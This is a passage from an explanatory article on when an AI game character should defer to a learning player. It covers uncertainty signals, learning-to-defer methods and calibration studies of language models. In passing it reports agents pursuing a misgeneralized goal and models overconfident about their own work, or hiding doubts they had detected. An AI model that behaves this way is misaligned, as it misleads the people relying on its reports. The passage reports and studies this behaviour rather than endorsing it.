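Settling on one hypothesis that happens to fit the data is riskier still. In another of their examples, an agent travels repeatedly between two points and can choose from three routes. Each stretch carries a penalty that depends on three features, and the agent has to work out the weight of each feature. After one trip along the middle route, weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit its data, but so do the true weights of 1, 2 and 0. An agent that settles on the first set will calculate that the middle route has the lowest penalty, at 13, so it will keep taking that route and never discover that the top one has a penalty of 12. A KWIK learner would detect that its data don't determine the third weight, and would try the top route.

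A character that must never be wrong can also end up saying "I don't know" too often. Suppose a door opens only when certain levers out of $n$ are all on. A learner that guesses "shut" whenever it's unsure will make at most $n+1$ mistakes. One that must never make a mistake can need to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like $2^{n/2}$. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) covers learners between these two, which may make a set number of mistakes in return for saying "I don't know" less often. That seems a better fit for a puzzle game, where pulling the wrong lever usually wastes a few seconds.

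### Signals that the software can compute

Keeping a list of every possible hypothesis is rarely practical in a game of any size, so designers use rougher signals.

**Failure to find a plan** is the signal in Qookies. It shows that the planner lacks something it needs to reach the goal, but not what is missing. Even with perfect models, a planner that searches only ten steps ahead will find no plan for a puzzle that takes eleven. The signal also gives no warning when the planner finds a plan based on a false model.

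One sign that the character may not know enough is an unfamiliar state. The software measures how much the current situation differs from those in training. One common method, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network $\phi$ to map familiar situations to points close to a centre $c$. The distance $\lVert \phi(x)-c \rVert$ then measures how novel a situation $x$ is. This can detect a room or an object that looks new, but it misses familiar-looking objects that behave in a new way, and it may flag changes that don't matter, such as new wallpaper.

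**Disagreement.** Developers train several copies of a model from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data, and measure how far their predictions spread. The copies tend to diverge where they had little data to learn from. What they get wrong together doesn't show. For a numerical prediction, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

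Disagreement among the copies reflects only variance, so it misses bias, the error that remains after averaging over all the copies. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes such estimates of uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". They add that many methods also miss part of the variance, because they change the random starting point but not the data. For example, ten copies of Yuki's planner might have different starting points but all have watched the same lever.

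Copies of a model can disagree less even as their errors grow. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three copies of a model that predicts what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. Under normal conditions, disagreement between the copies was a decent guide to the error one step ahead (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead, with the models working from their own predictions as they would inside a planner. On a slippery floor, the error nearly tripled, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

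The copies had learned to ignore the block's motion because they could predict well without that information on the normal floor. So when the block began to slide, none of them used information that could lower their confidence. The three copies had far less training than the published model they were based on, but that model also ignored the block's motion.

**A low probability for the chosen action** can be a sign that the character does not know enough. Many game-playing programs assign a probability to each available action. Three common measures of confidence are the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is higher when the probabilities are more even.

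| Probabilities of three actions | Highest | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.08 |

All three measures detect hesitation. But a program may split its probabilities between two levers because either would work equally well, in which case it has no reason to ask. A program that has learned a bad habit can also give a bad move a very high probability, so these measures can miss the problem.

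The software can measure **surprise** by comparing what happened after it acted with what it predicted. In the block-pushing experiment, surprise doubled on the slippery floor, so it detected the change that disagreement missed. But it comes too late to prevent the first mistake.

A developer can also prompt a language model to rate its own confidence. How far to trust that rating is discussed below.

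### Not knowing what the player wants

All of these signals concern how the world works or which action to take. A character can understand every object in the room and still do the wrong thing because it has misunderstood the goal.

CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game, is the standard example. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still moved competently, but it seemed to have learned "move right" instead of "get the coin".

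Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. The agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and novelty detection did about as well as random asking.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program that received the screen image triggered requests 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that received only the agent's internal state triggered requests 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and tended to do so near ledges. They concluded that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no signal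 based on that state could have revealed that the agent was wrong to ignore the coin.

In Qookies, a player who says "Help me with the letters" might want Yuki to finish the level, demonstrate one lever or give a hint. Watching the player use more levers won't settle which. Yuki could keep a list of possible goals, much as a KWIK learner keeps a list of hypotheses, and ask only when they call for different actions. If the player wants either the B or all three letters, and the B comes first anyway, Yuki can light it without asking. (The game's menus already remove some of the ambiguity, because players choose between talking and acting.)

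### Testing the signals against each other

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control". At every step, a rule determines whether a novice program or an expert program controls the character or robot. Using the expert lowers the rule's score, and the researchers test how well the rule does with small and large penalties.

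The results cover 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games including CoinRun, and five tasks for a robot arm. The 23 methods include several measures of action probability, Deep SVDD with different inputs, and simple rules such as tossing a coin at each step. A further set of rules, trained by reinforcement learning with access to the expert and the test tasks, serves as an upper benchmark.

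No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a preset rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The methods based on action probabilities clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. In the video games and robot tasks, the practical methods often fell well short of the upper benchmark.

Choosing a method for deciding when to ask is hard because the expert isn't available during training. The novice has mastered its training tasks, so a developer who tuned the method on those tasks would conclude that the novice should never ask. To work around this, Danesh and colleagues train a deliberately weak novice on less data and use the ordinary novice as the expert. Methods chosen this way collectively performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

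The rehearsal requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, which a developer may not have. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitable weak novice, so the results may make the approach look somewhat better than it is.

Better rehearsals wouldn't have helped much. When the researchers chose between the same rules using the real test conditions, performance barely improved in most environments. Replacing those rules with ones trained by reinforcement learning brought large gains in 10 environments, so a rule that applies a single cut-off to a single number seems too simple.

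An earlier experiment also suggests that training a program to decide when to ask for help can improve its performance. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) trained a simulated robot to do this as it found its way through buildings, with a route planner in place of the human. The robot's success rate rose from 52% to 91%, with the planner controlling it 30% of the time. When a real person helped in a new virtual building, the rate rose from under 10% to 93%.

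The partner in these experiments knows what to do, but the player in Qookies may know as little as Yuki. Even a perfect signal that Yuki doesn't know what to do wouldn't show whether the player does.

### Do language models know their limits?

A model's stated confidence can be good in two ways. It is well *calibrated* if it matches how often the model succeeds, so that, for example, the model succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. It *discriminates* well if it is higher for tasks the model will get right than for tasks it will get wrong. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

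In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both on 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model reviewed finished work by another copy of itself and estimated the chance that the work was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
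| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence looks worse than the poor discrimination but is easier to fix. Kaddour and colleagues could almost eliminate GPT's calibration error by rescaling its estimates. But a rescaled model that gives an estimate of about 35% for nearly every task is no use for deciding when to defer. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate didn't help GPT, but it improved discrimination to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, though with 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance.

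Asking several models isn't a reliable fix either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. *Wrong Together* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that simulate people's answers to questions, where 58% of the variance in their errors was common to the models.

A character that learns alongside the player would need to learn its own limits from experience. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can do this by offering them a series of nine programming jobs. The models could turn down any job, and they earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers picked jobs so that each model could do about half of them.

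Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier and was accepting about half by the fifth job, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. The models that improved did so mostly by turning down more jobs, not by getting much better at telling which ones they could do. In a separate experiment on longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. So a character might learn from its failures to be more cautious in general without learning where caution is needed.

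Leading models now know far more than the ones in these studies. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions and penalises wrong guesses, so a model scores better by declining than by making something up. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79% of answers correct and an overall score of 67. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, these figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and declines 9%. It would still be guessing on more than half of the questions it can't answer. A different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest rate of wrong guesses.

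A model may also detect a problem without reporting it. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents evidence that contradicted either itself or the agents' existing beliefs. The agents often detected the conflict early in the task, but several gave wrong final answers without mentioning any remaining doubt. When instructed to report uncertainty, they often did so more, but their answers became somewhat less accurate.

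None of these studies involves levers, and a language model's confidence about a lever in Qookies would come mostly from the general text it was trained on, not from events in the level. Yuki would do better to use the planner's signals for the puzzles and reserve the language model's stated confidence for conversations about physics.

### Why a confident mistake gets through

The quantum lever from earlier can be on, off or both. Suppose Yuki's software classifies it as an ordinary lever and applies the old model to it.

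| Signal | What it would show before Yuki acts |
|---|---|
| No plan | Nothing, because the planner finds a plan |
| Unfamiliar state | Nothing, if the software checks for novelty after filing the lever as an ordinary one |
| Disagreement | Nothing, if every copy learned from the same lever and sorts objects the same way |
| Action probability | High confidence, because the plan promises a reward |
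| Stated confidence | Probably high, because the language model receives a finished plan to put into words |

The signals fail together because most of them depend on the same mistaken model. The software discards the one detail that matters, the lever's extra setting, before the signals are used. This suggests checking for novelty before sorting objects into kinds. YRC-Bench offers some support for this. In 15 of the 19 environments, the rules trained by reinforcement learning did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal information.

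Yuki's planner could also keep a rival hypothesis for a while, such as "levers with a third setting work differently". The two hypotheses would make different predictions about the new lever, so Yuki would have a specific reason to ask. But the developers would have to decide which differences justify a rival hypothesis, because if every scratch on a lever did, Yuki would be back to 18 admissions.

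Otherwise, only an unexpected result will reveal the mistake. That may be too late for a robot on a slippery floor, but in a puzzle game Yuki can usually switch the lever back.

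## Where should the threshold for deferring lie, and how should it move as both learn?

The right threshold for deferring depends on both partners' chances of success, so it moves whenever either of them learns something. Suppose Yuki has a 30% chance of setting a lever correctly. Yuki should hand the lever over if the player has a 50% chance, but should probably try it if the player has only a 20% chance. In a learning game, Yuki has another reason to defer, because players need practice even at things Yuki could do better.

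Most methods for setting a threshold leave out the human's half of this comparison because they assume the human is an expert who gives the right answer. A player who is still learning the game often won't give the right answer.

### Comparing the two partners

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to choose between its own answer and a human's. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard version before extending it. One part of the system predicts an answer, and another decides whether to use that answer or hand over. A wrong answer costs one point, whoever gives it. The best rule is then to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right:

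$$p_{\text{human}}(x) \ge p_{\text{AI}}(x).$$

Both probabilities are specific to the situation $x$. A player who struggles with levers in general may still know what this one does because they used it a minute ago.

Deferring has a downside too. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a consultation fee to the prediction error whenever the system uses an expert's answer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the experts can review only so many cases at once, so the downside of another request depends on how busy they are. Similarly, in a game, interrupting a player who is halfway through another puzzle is more disruptive than interrupting one who has just opened the menu.

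Neither formula includes a benefit to the human from answering, which makes sense if the human is a radiologist with a queue of patients. A learning game needs one. If $c$ is the cost of interrupting the player and $v$ is the value of the practice, the character should defer when

$$p_{\text{human}} + v - c \ge p_{\text{AI}}.$$

The designer sets $v$ by judging what the game is for. All four numbers are on the same scale, so $v = 0.2$ means the designer would accept a 20-percentage-point lower chance of getting this move right in return for the practice.

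Here is how the rule works with made-up numbers:

| Situation | Player | Yuki | $c$ | $v$ | Player $+\,v-c$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | Yuki defers |
| Later | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 | Yuki acts |
| Later, counting practice | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Yuki defers |

Both partners improve between the early and later situations, but Yuki improves more and takes over. Counting practice reverses who takes over, without changing either partner's abilities.

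### Why the AI's own uncertainty is only half of it

The same rule can be written as a threshold on Yuki's expected error, $1 - p_{\text{AI}}$. Yuki defers when

$$1 - p_{\text{AI}} \ge 1 - p_{\text{human}} - v + c.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the player and the designer's priorities. In the table, this threshold starts at 0.55, falls to 0.35 as the player improves, and to 0.15 once practice is counted. A fixed threshold of, say, 0.5 therefore suits only one kind of player at one point in the game.

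Yuki's actual rule, to act whenever its planner finds a plan, is even cruder. It amounts to setting $p_{\text{AI}}$ to 1 when there is a plan and 0 when there isn't. The rule doesn't take the player's ability into account.

Ignoring the player's ability matters most when the character can defer only occasionally. Suppose Yuki may hand over only one of two levers. Yuki has a 30% chance of success with the first, where the player has 20%, and a 60% chance with the second, where the player has 90%. Yuki is less sure about the first lever, but handing it over would lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points, while handing over the second would raise it by 30. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) ranks cases by the difference between the machine's loss and the human's, and defers only where the machine's is higher. It also finds that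 a record of which cases were worth deferring isn't enough to work out the best rule for new cases. That requires the size of both losses, so Yuki would have to track the player's results as well as its own.

Handing over the whole decision can also waste what the AI knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that a system that defers is only as accurate as whichever partner answers, while one that asks for the human's information and combines it with its own can do better. For example, the player may know which slot is wired to the T while Yuki knows how the lever works, so neither can reliably light the letter alone. Yuki could ask "Which slot goes to the T?" and finish the job, though in a learning game it might be better for Yuki to explain the lever and let the player combine the two facts.

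### Starting from a budget of interruptions

It's hard to estimate how likely a person is to be right, so designers often start from a number that is easier to choose, such as how often the system may interrupt. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with robots that learn by copying a person's demonstrations. The person also takes over from time to time to correct the robot.

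The robot asks for help if its situation is too novel or too risky. It measures novelty by how much several copies of its control program disagree about what to do. It measures risk as one minus its estimated chance of finishing the task, with later success counting for less.

The supervisor chooses a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps at which the robot may ask. The software sets each threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores from the robot's past situations. With 1,000 past situations and a budget of 1%, it puts the risk threshold just below the ten highest risk scores. If the tenth-highest score is 0.83 and the eleventh is 0.81, the robot will ask whenever the risk goes above about 0.82.

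Novelty and risk each have their own threshold, so total requests can exceed the budget. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, nearly 2% in all.

The robot uses stricter conditions for taking control back than for handing it over. Its risk has to fall below the median, and its own choice of action has to be close to the person's. This stops control from switching rapidly back and forth. Yuki would need a similar rule, or it might hand over a lever and take it back a second later.

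Hoque and colleagues also tested the method with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help.

| Method for deciding when to ask | Interventions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger, an earlier method | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger, an earlier method | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |

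Robots using ThriftyDAgger threaded nearly twice as many rings as those using LazyDAgger, while interrupting people only slightly less often, so the timing of requests seems to matter as well as their number. When people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, the robots threaded only 5.1 rings.

In a separate test, robots trained with ThriftyDAgger threaded the ring unaided in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for robots trained with a person choosing when to step in. But the person made 43.6 moves per training attempt with ThriftyDAgger, against 20.3 without it, so more teaching may explain some of the advantage.

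For a character that learns, the main drawback of a quantile is that it moves with the scores. If Yuki improved until every risk was half as large, and the software recalculated the threshold, Yuki would still ask about the riskiest 1% of situations. Hoque and colleagues suggest allowing more requests during training than afterwards, but somebody still has to decide how quickly the budget should fall.

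### Starting from an acceptable failure rate

A designer may care more about how often things go wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a system called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model:

1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model assigns each option a probability.
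3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If both remain after the cut-off is applied, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The developers collect $N$ example scenarios, label the right action in each, and record one minus the probability that the model gave it. If they'll accept a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, they sort these scores from lowest to highest and take number

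$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

Ren and colleagues use 400 scenarios to set the threshold. For a failure rate of 15%, the software would take the 341st-lowest score as its cutoff. If that score is 0.8, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives five options probabilities of 0.70, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, only the first is kept and the robot acts. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the first two are kept and the robot asks.

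KnowNo then makes the cut-off a little more cautious, so that the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding for the scenarios the developers happened to collect. For plans with several steps, it calibrates on the least confident step of each. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, although poor ones lead to more requests for help than necessary. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

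The guarantee requires new situations to come from the same mix as the calibration examples, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary levers comes with no guarantee for the quantum levers in the next level. Co-learning makes this harder because a character that has watched ten levers will assign different probabilities from one that has watched none, so the old threshold may no longer fit.

### Learning from when people step in

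Designers can also let people show the system where the threshold should be. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes AIM, a method that learns to predict when a supervisor would intervene. The supervisor watches the first one or two attempts and takes over when necessary. After that, the robot decides when to ask for help.

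AIM trains a score $Q(s,a)$ that should be high if the supervisor would step in when the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The supervisor's own action $a_h$ gets a target of $-1$. The robot's action $a_r$ gets a target of $+1$ if it differs from the supervisor's by more than a set tolerance. The training loss is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|Q(s,a_h)+1|^2\,\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\,f(a_r,a_h)\,|Q(s,a_r)-1|^2\,\right],$$

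where $f$ is 1 if the two actions differ by more than the tolerance and 0 if they don't. Another term in the loss passes the scores back to earlier situations, so that a robot car can ask for help before it reaches the roadblock.

The robot asks for help when its score is above the 95th percentile of scores from situations it has handled alone, and the software updates this cut-off after each demonstration. The robot takes control back once the gap between its choice and the supervisor's is down to about its past average.

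This method can respond to learning better than one based on uncertainty alone. As long as the robot turns where the supervisor would brake, the score there stays high, even if the robot has been to that spot many times and all copies of its program agree. Once it has learned to brake, $f$ becomes 0 and nothing pushes the score up any more. (The cut-off is still a quantile, so it ought to fall along with the scores. Cai and colleagues find that requests become rarer anyway, perhaps because the stored situations include many from when the robot was worse.)

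Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". In a driving simulator, after about 2,000 steps of expert help each, AIM's agents reached their destination in 82% of tests and ThriftyDAgger's in 58%, a relative improvement of about 40%. But the expert controlled 24% of AIM's training steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's, so in this task AIM made better use of the help without reducing the expert's share of the steps. In a grid maze, AIM succeeded more often with less help, reaching 63% success after about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% after 2,000.

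Cai and colleagues tested AIM with other trained programs in place of real people, and they assume that the expert behaves correctly.

| Method | What the designer chooses | What happens as the AI improves | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | The share of steps at which the AI may ask | It asks about as often, unless the designer lowers the budget | Demonstrate the right actions |
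| KnowNo | An acceptable failure rate | It asks less if it becomes surer of the right action, but needs recalibrating | Pick the right option |
| AIM | A percentile, and how many attempts to supervise | It asks less where it has come to agree with the human | Correct the right mistakes |

None of these methods estimates how likely the human is to be right.

### When the human's ability changes

Mou and colleagues do estimate this, and let it change over time. They were mainly thinking of fatigue. In one study they cite, 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. Their rule is to defer when

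$$p_{\text{human}}(x,t) \ge p_{\text{AI}}(x),$$

where $t$ is the position of a case in the session. The AI's side doesn't depend on time, because its task stays the same and it has finished training. For Yuki, both sides would need a $t$.

The system uses the current case and whether the expert got the last deferred case right. In an image-sorting test with three experts, it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%, compared with a version that ignored time. On chest X-rays, it raised the average score for telling images with a finding from those without from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

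The researchers simulated these experts by generating right and wrong answers from curves showing how accuracy changes over a session. For the X-rays, they also exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart. Replaying real answers from the three people whose data produced the image-sorting curves gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain was too uncertain to establish an improvement.

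One of their tests is closer to a player who is learning. The simulated expert, who labels abusive tweets, improves along a practice curve,

$$p_t = p_\infty - (p_\infty - p_1)\,t^{-k},$$

where $p_1$ is the accuracy at the first attempt, $p_\infty$ is the level that it approaches, and $k$ sets the speed. The system that tracked time was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the one that didn't. To see what such a curve implies for a game, take a player who starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.9, with $k = 0.5$. This player reaches 0.7 at the fourth attempt, 0.8 at the sixteenth and 0.86 at the hundredth. So the threshold has to move fastest in the first few attempts, when the software knows least about the player.

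A typical learning curve may be a good enough first estimate of a player's skill. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the image-sorting experts, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points, because it had already learned how their accuracy usually changed. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern. The Qookies developers could measure how test players improve at levers, start every new player on the average curve, and then adjust it for each player.

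The system sees how well the human does only on the cases it defers. Suppose the player has a 40% chance of succeeding with a lever and Yuki has a 60% chance, so Yuki stops deferring. If the player then improves to 80% by practising elsewhere, Yuki's estimate of the player's chance stays at 40%, and Yuki keeps acting instead of deferring. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check whether the human has improved.

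A game has an advantage here because it records every lever the player pulls, including those that Yuki never handed over. But these records overstate how well the player would do on the levers they ask Yuki about, because people tend to ask for help when they're stuck. Someone who gets 80% of levers right overall may get only 40% of those right. Yuki has to hand some of them back to measure the second number.

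### Learning the rule while playing

The simplest way to check is to defer at random now and then. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps learning its deferral rule while the available experts and their reliability change. With probability $1-\gamma$ it makes the choice that looks best, and with probability $\gamma$ it picks at random from all the available answers and experts. It then learns only how that choice turned out.

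In their main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with three simulated experts, who gradually switched which topics they were good at. After $t$ stories, the chance of a random pick was

$$\gamma_t = \min\{1/2,\ 10/\sqrt{t}\}.$$

Under this schedule, the probability of choosing at random is one half for the first 400 stories and still 10% at the ten-thousandth. Players in the Qookies study sent Yuki only a few messages each, so Yuki would choose at random half the time for the whole game. A character can't learn a deferral rule from scratch with one player, so it has to start from what other players did.

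*To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses an easier problem. The language model stays fixed, and the system learns only how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence. If Yuki's language model had been right in 55% of the cases where it stated 80% confidence, the software would use 0.55 in the comparison. The software could pool players' experiences to learn this number, since it describes the model rather than the player.

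For the player's side, *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a system on a range of experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of that person's past decisions. One version gives more weight to decisions on similar cases, so it still defers cars to a person who is poor overall but good at recognising them. In a simple demonstration with experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, a system built around the average expert deferred the same cases to all of them. The adaptive system deferred nothing to the worst expert and a whole cluster of hard cases to the best.

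The system needed between 50 and 140 decisions per person in the image tests, and the experts were again artificial. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a doctor could do a few warm-up diagnoses before a shift. Qookies could use its opening levels in the same way, but including even 50 lever decisions would make the opening long.

Before it had any examples, one version of the system handled almost 99% of cases itself, which Tailor and colleagues consider safe. That may be true in a hospital, but in a learning game Yuki would then do nearly everything for the very players it knew nothing about. Starting from the average player, as another version does, makes more sense here.

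### Asking only when the other partner can help

Asking for help is also pointless when the partner can't do the task either. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model that learns to use websites and, when it fails, can ask a larger model, GPT-4o, for a demonstration. GPT-4o itself completes only 84 of 125 tasks in one set and 73 of 150 in another.

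The software therefore remembers earlier failures and whether the teacher managed to solve them. When a new task $x$ goes wrong, it looks up similar ones and estimates the teacher's chance as

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the similarity of past task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher solved it and 0 if not. Suppose three past tasks have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the teacher solved the first and last. The estimate is $1.0/1.5 \approx 0.67$, well above the cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.35 that the researchers used, so the model asks. Had the teacher solved only the last one, the estimate would be 0.13 and the model wouldn't bother. If the software has seen too few similar tasks, it asks anyway to find out.

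In a replay of recorded failures, this rule took 45 requests to get 20 usable demonstrations, while asking in random order took about 57. The full method, which also trims the demonstrations before training on them, made 22.6% fewer requests on average across four comparisons, but the small model's success rate fell somewhat in three of them and rose in the other.

A version for Yuki would be simple to build. The game would record which problems Yuki handed over and whether the player solved them, and Yuki would hand over a new problem if the player had usually solved similar ones. Applied strictly, this rule would stop Yuki from deferring on the problems the player finds hardest, including those they were just about to learn to solve.

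### Deferring so that the player gets better

Deferring gives the player practice, which changes how it compares with acting. Suppose Yuki gets a certain kind of lever right 70% of the time and the player 60%, an interruption carries a penalty of 0.05, and each attempt raises the player's chance of success by 0.05. If practice is given no value, Yuki always acts, because deferring scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and acting scores 0.70. The player then never gets the attempts that would make deferring the better choice.

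If Yuki defers anyway, the pair loses 0.15 on the first lever, 0.10 on the second and 0.05 on the third. They break even on the fourth and then gain 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. By the seventh lever, the gains have paid for the losses. So with only four such levers left in the game, deferring would cost more than it returned, while with twenty it would be well worth it. (This assumes that the player learns nothing from watching and that Yuki doesn't improve. If either is false, practice takes longer to pay off.)

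Part of $v$ is therefore the benefit at later levers, which a developer could estimate from how fast players improve. The rest is the value of what players take away from the game, which matters more if the aim is to teach quantum physics.

The value of practice, $v$, has to change as the player learns. With $v = 0.2$ and $c = 0.05$, Yuki would defer to any player with at least an 85% chance of success, even if Yuki never made a mistake. A player that skilled has little left to learn from this kind of lever, so $v$ should be close to zero by then. It should also be low for a player who could only guess, so practice is probably most valuable between these two stages.

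*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a similar proposal for workplaces. The paper warns that people who hand routine work to AI may lose the skills they need when something goes wrong, and that junior staff may never acquire them. A system should therefore sometimes give people tasks it would otherwise have kept. For junior staff, it should track their progress and choose tasks in the "zone of proximal development", the educational term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The AI would do part of the work at first and withdraw as the person improved.

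Educators call such temporary help scaffolding, and it lets a character defer by degrees. Yuki could start by putting the lever in the slot and leaving the player to set it. Next time it could just point out the right slot, and after that it could leave the whole puzzle to the player. At each step, Yuki hands over a part that the player has a reasonable chance of getting right.

Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested any of this, and they note that too many requests can lead people to approve them without thinking. They also distinguish tasks by whether mistakes can be undone. This favours practice in a puzzle game, but a hospital can't let a trainee misread a scan to gain experience.

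### When the player is a beginner too

KnowNo's guarantee shows how much depends on having an expert. It assumes that the person always picks the right option when asked. Suppose the designer accepts a 15% failure rate, Yuki asks in half of all situations, and the player picks wrongly in 40% of those. Failures could then reach

$$0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.35,$$

so the promised success rate drops from 85% to 65%. Lowering the accepted failure rate may not help, since Yuki would then ask more often and give the player more chances to be wrong.

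In AIM and ThriftyDAgger, the robot copies the human, so it can also learn the human's mistakes. A player might wrongly believe that a lever has to be off to light a letter, and correct Yuki for switching it on. AIM would then label Yuki's right move as a mistake. Once Yuki had learned the player's error, the two would agree, and Yuki would stop asking. Yuki's planner is partly protected against this because it learns from what the lever actually does.

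Learning together also makes the partners' mistakes more alike. A player and Yuki who have both seen only ordinary levers will probably make the same wrong prediction about a quantum lever, whereas a radiologist knows things that aren't in the AI's training data. When the player and Yuki are equally likely to be wrong, deferring mostly decides who makes the mistake. It may still be worth letting the player make it, since surprise is a good way to learn that the lever is different.

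Learning to defer depends on the system finding out who was right. This is more realistic in a game than in a clinic, where it can take months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. In Qookies, the result is clear immediately from whether the letter lights up.

If the player has a 15% chance and Yuki has 10%, the basic rule still gives the problem to the player, which doesn't help either of them much. The game could then demonstrate a single lever, as the teacher does in Chan and Baskin's design. Or Yuki could suggest an experiment instead of a solution. If the two can't tell whether a lever controls the I or the T, pulling it will show them. Yuki could propose the test, ask the player to predict the result, and let the player pull the lever.

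## What goes wrong when the character defers too rarely or too often?

A character that defers too rarely takes over the game or gives advice it has no basis for. One that defers too often interrupts the player, seems useless, or leaves them alone with a problem they can't solve. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly by making a character like Yuki defer more to some players than to others. The closest experiment used a naming game in which a program always accepted its human partner's proposals, never accepted them, or weighed each one.

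### Always giving in, never giving in, or weighing it up

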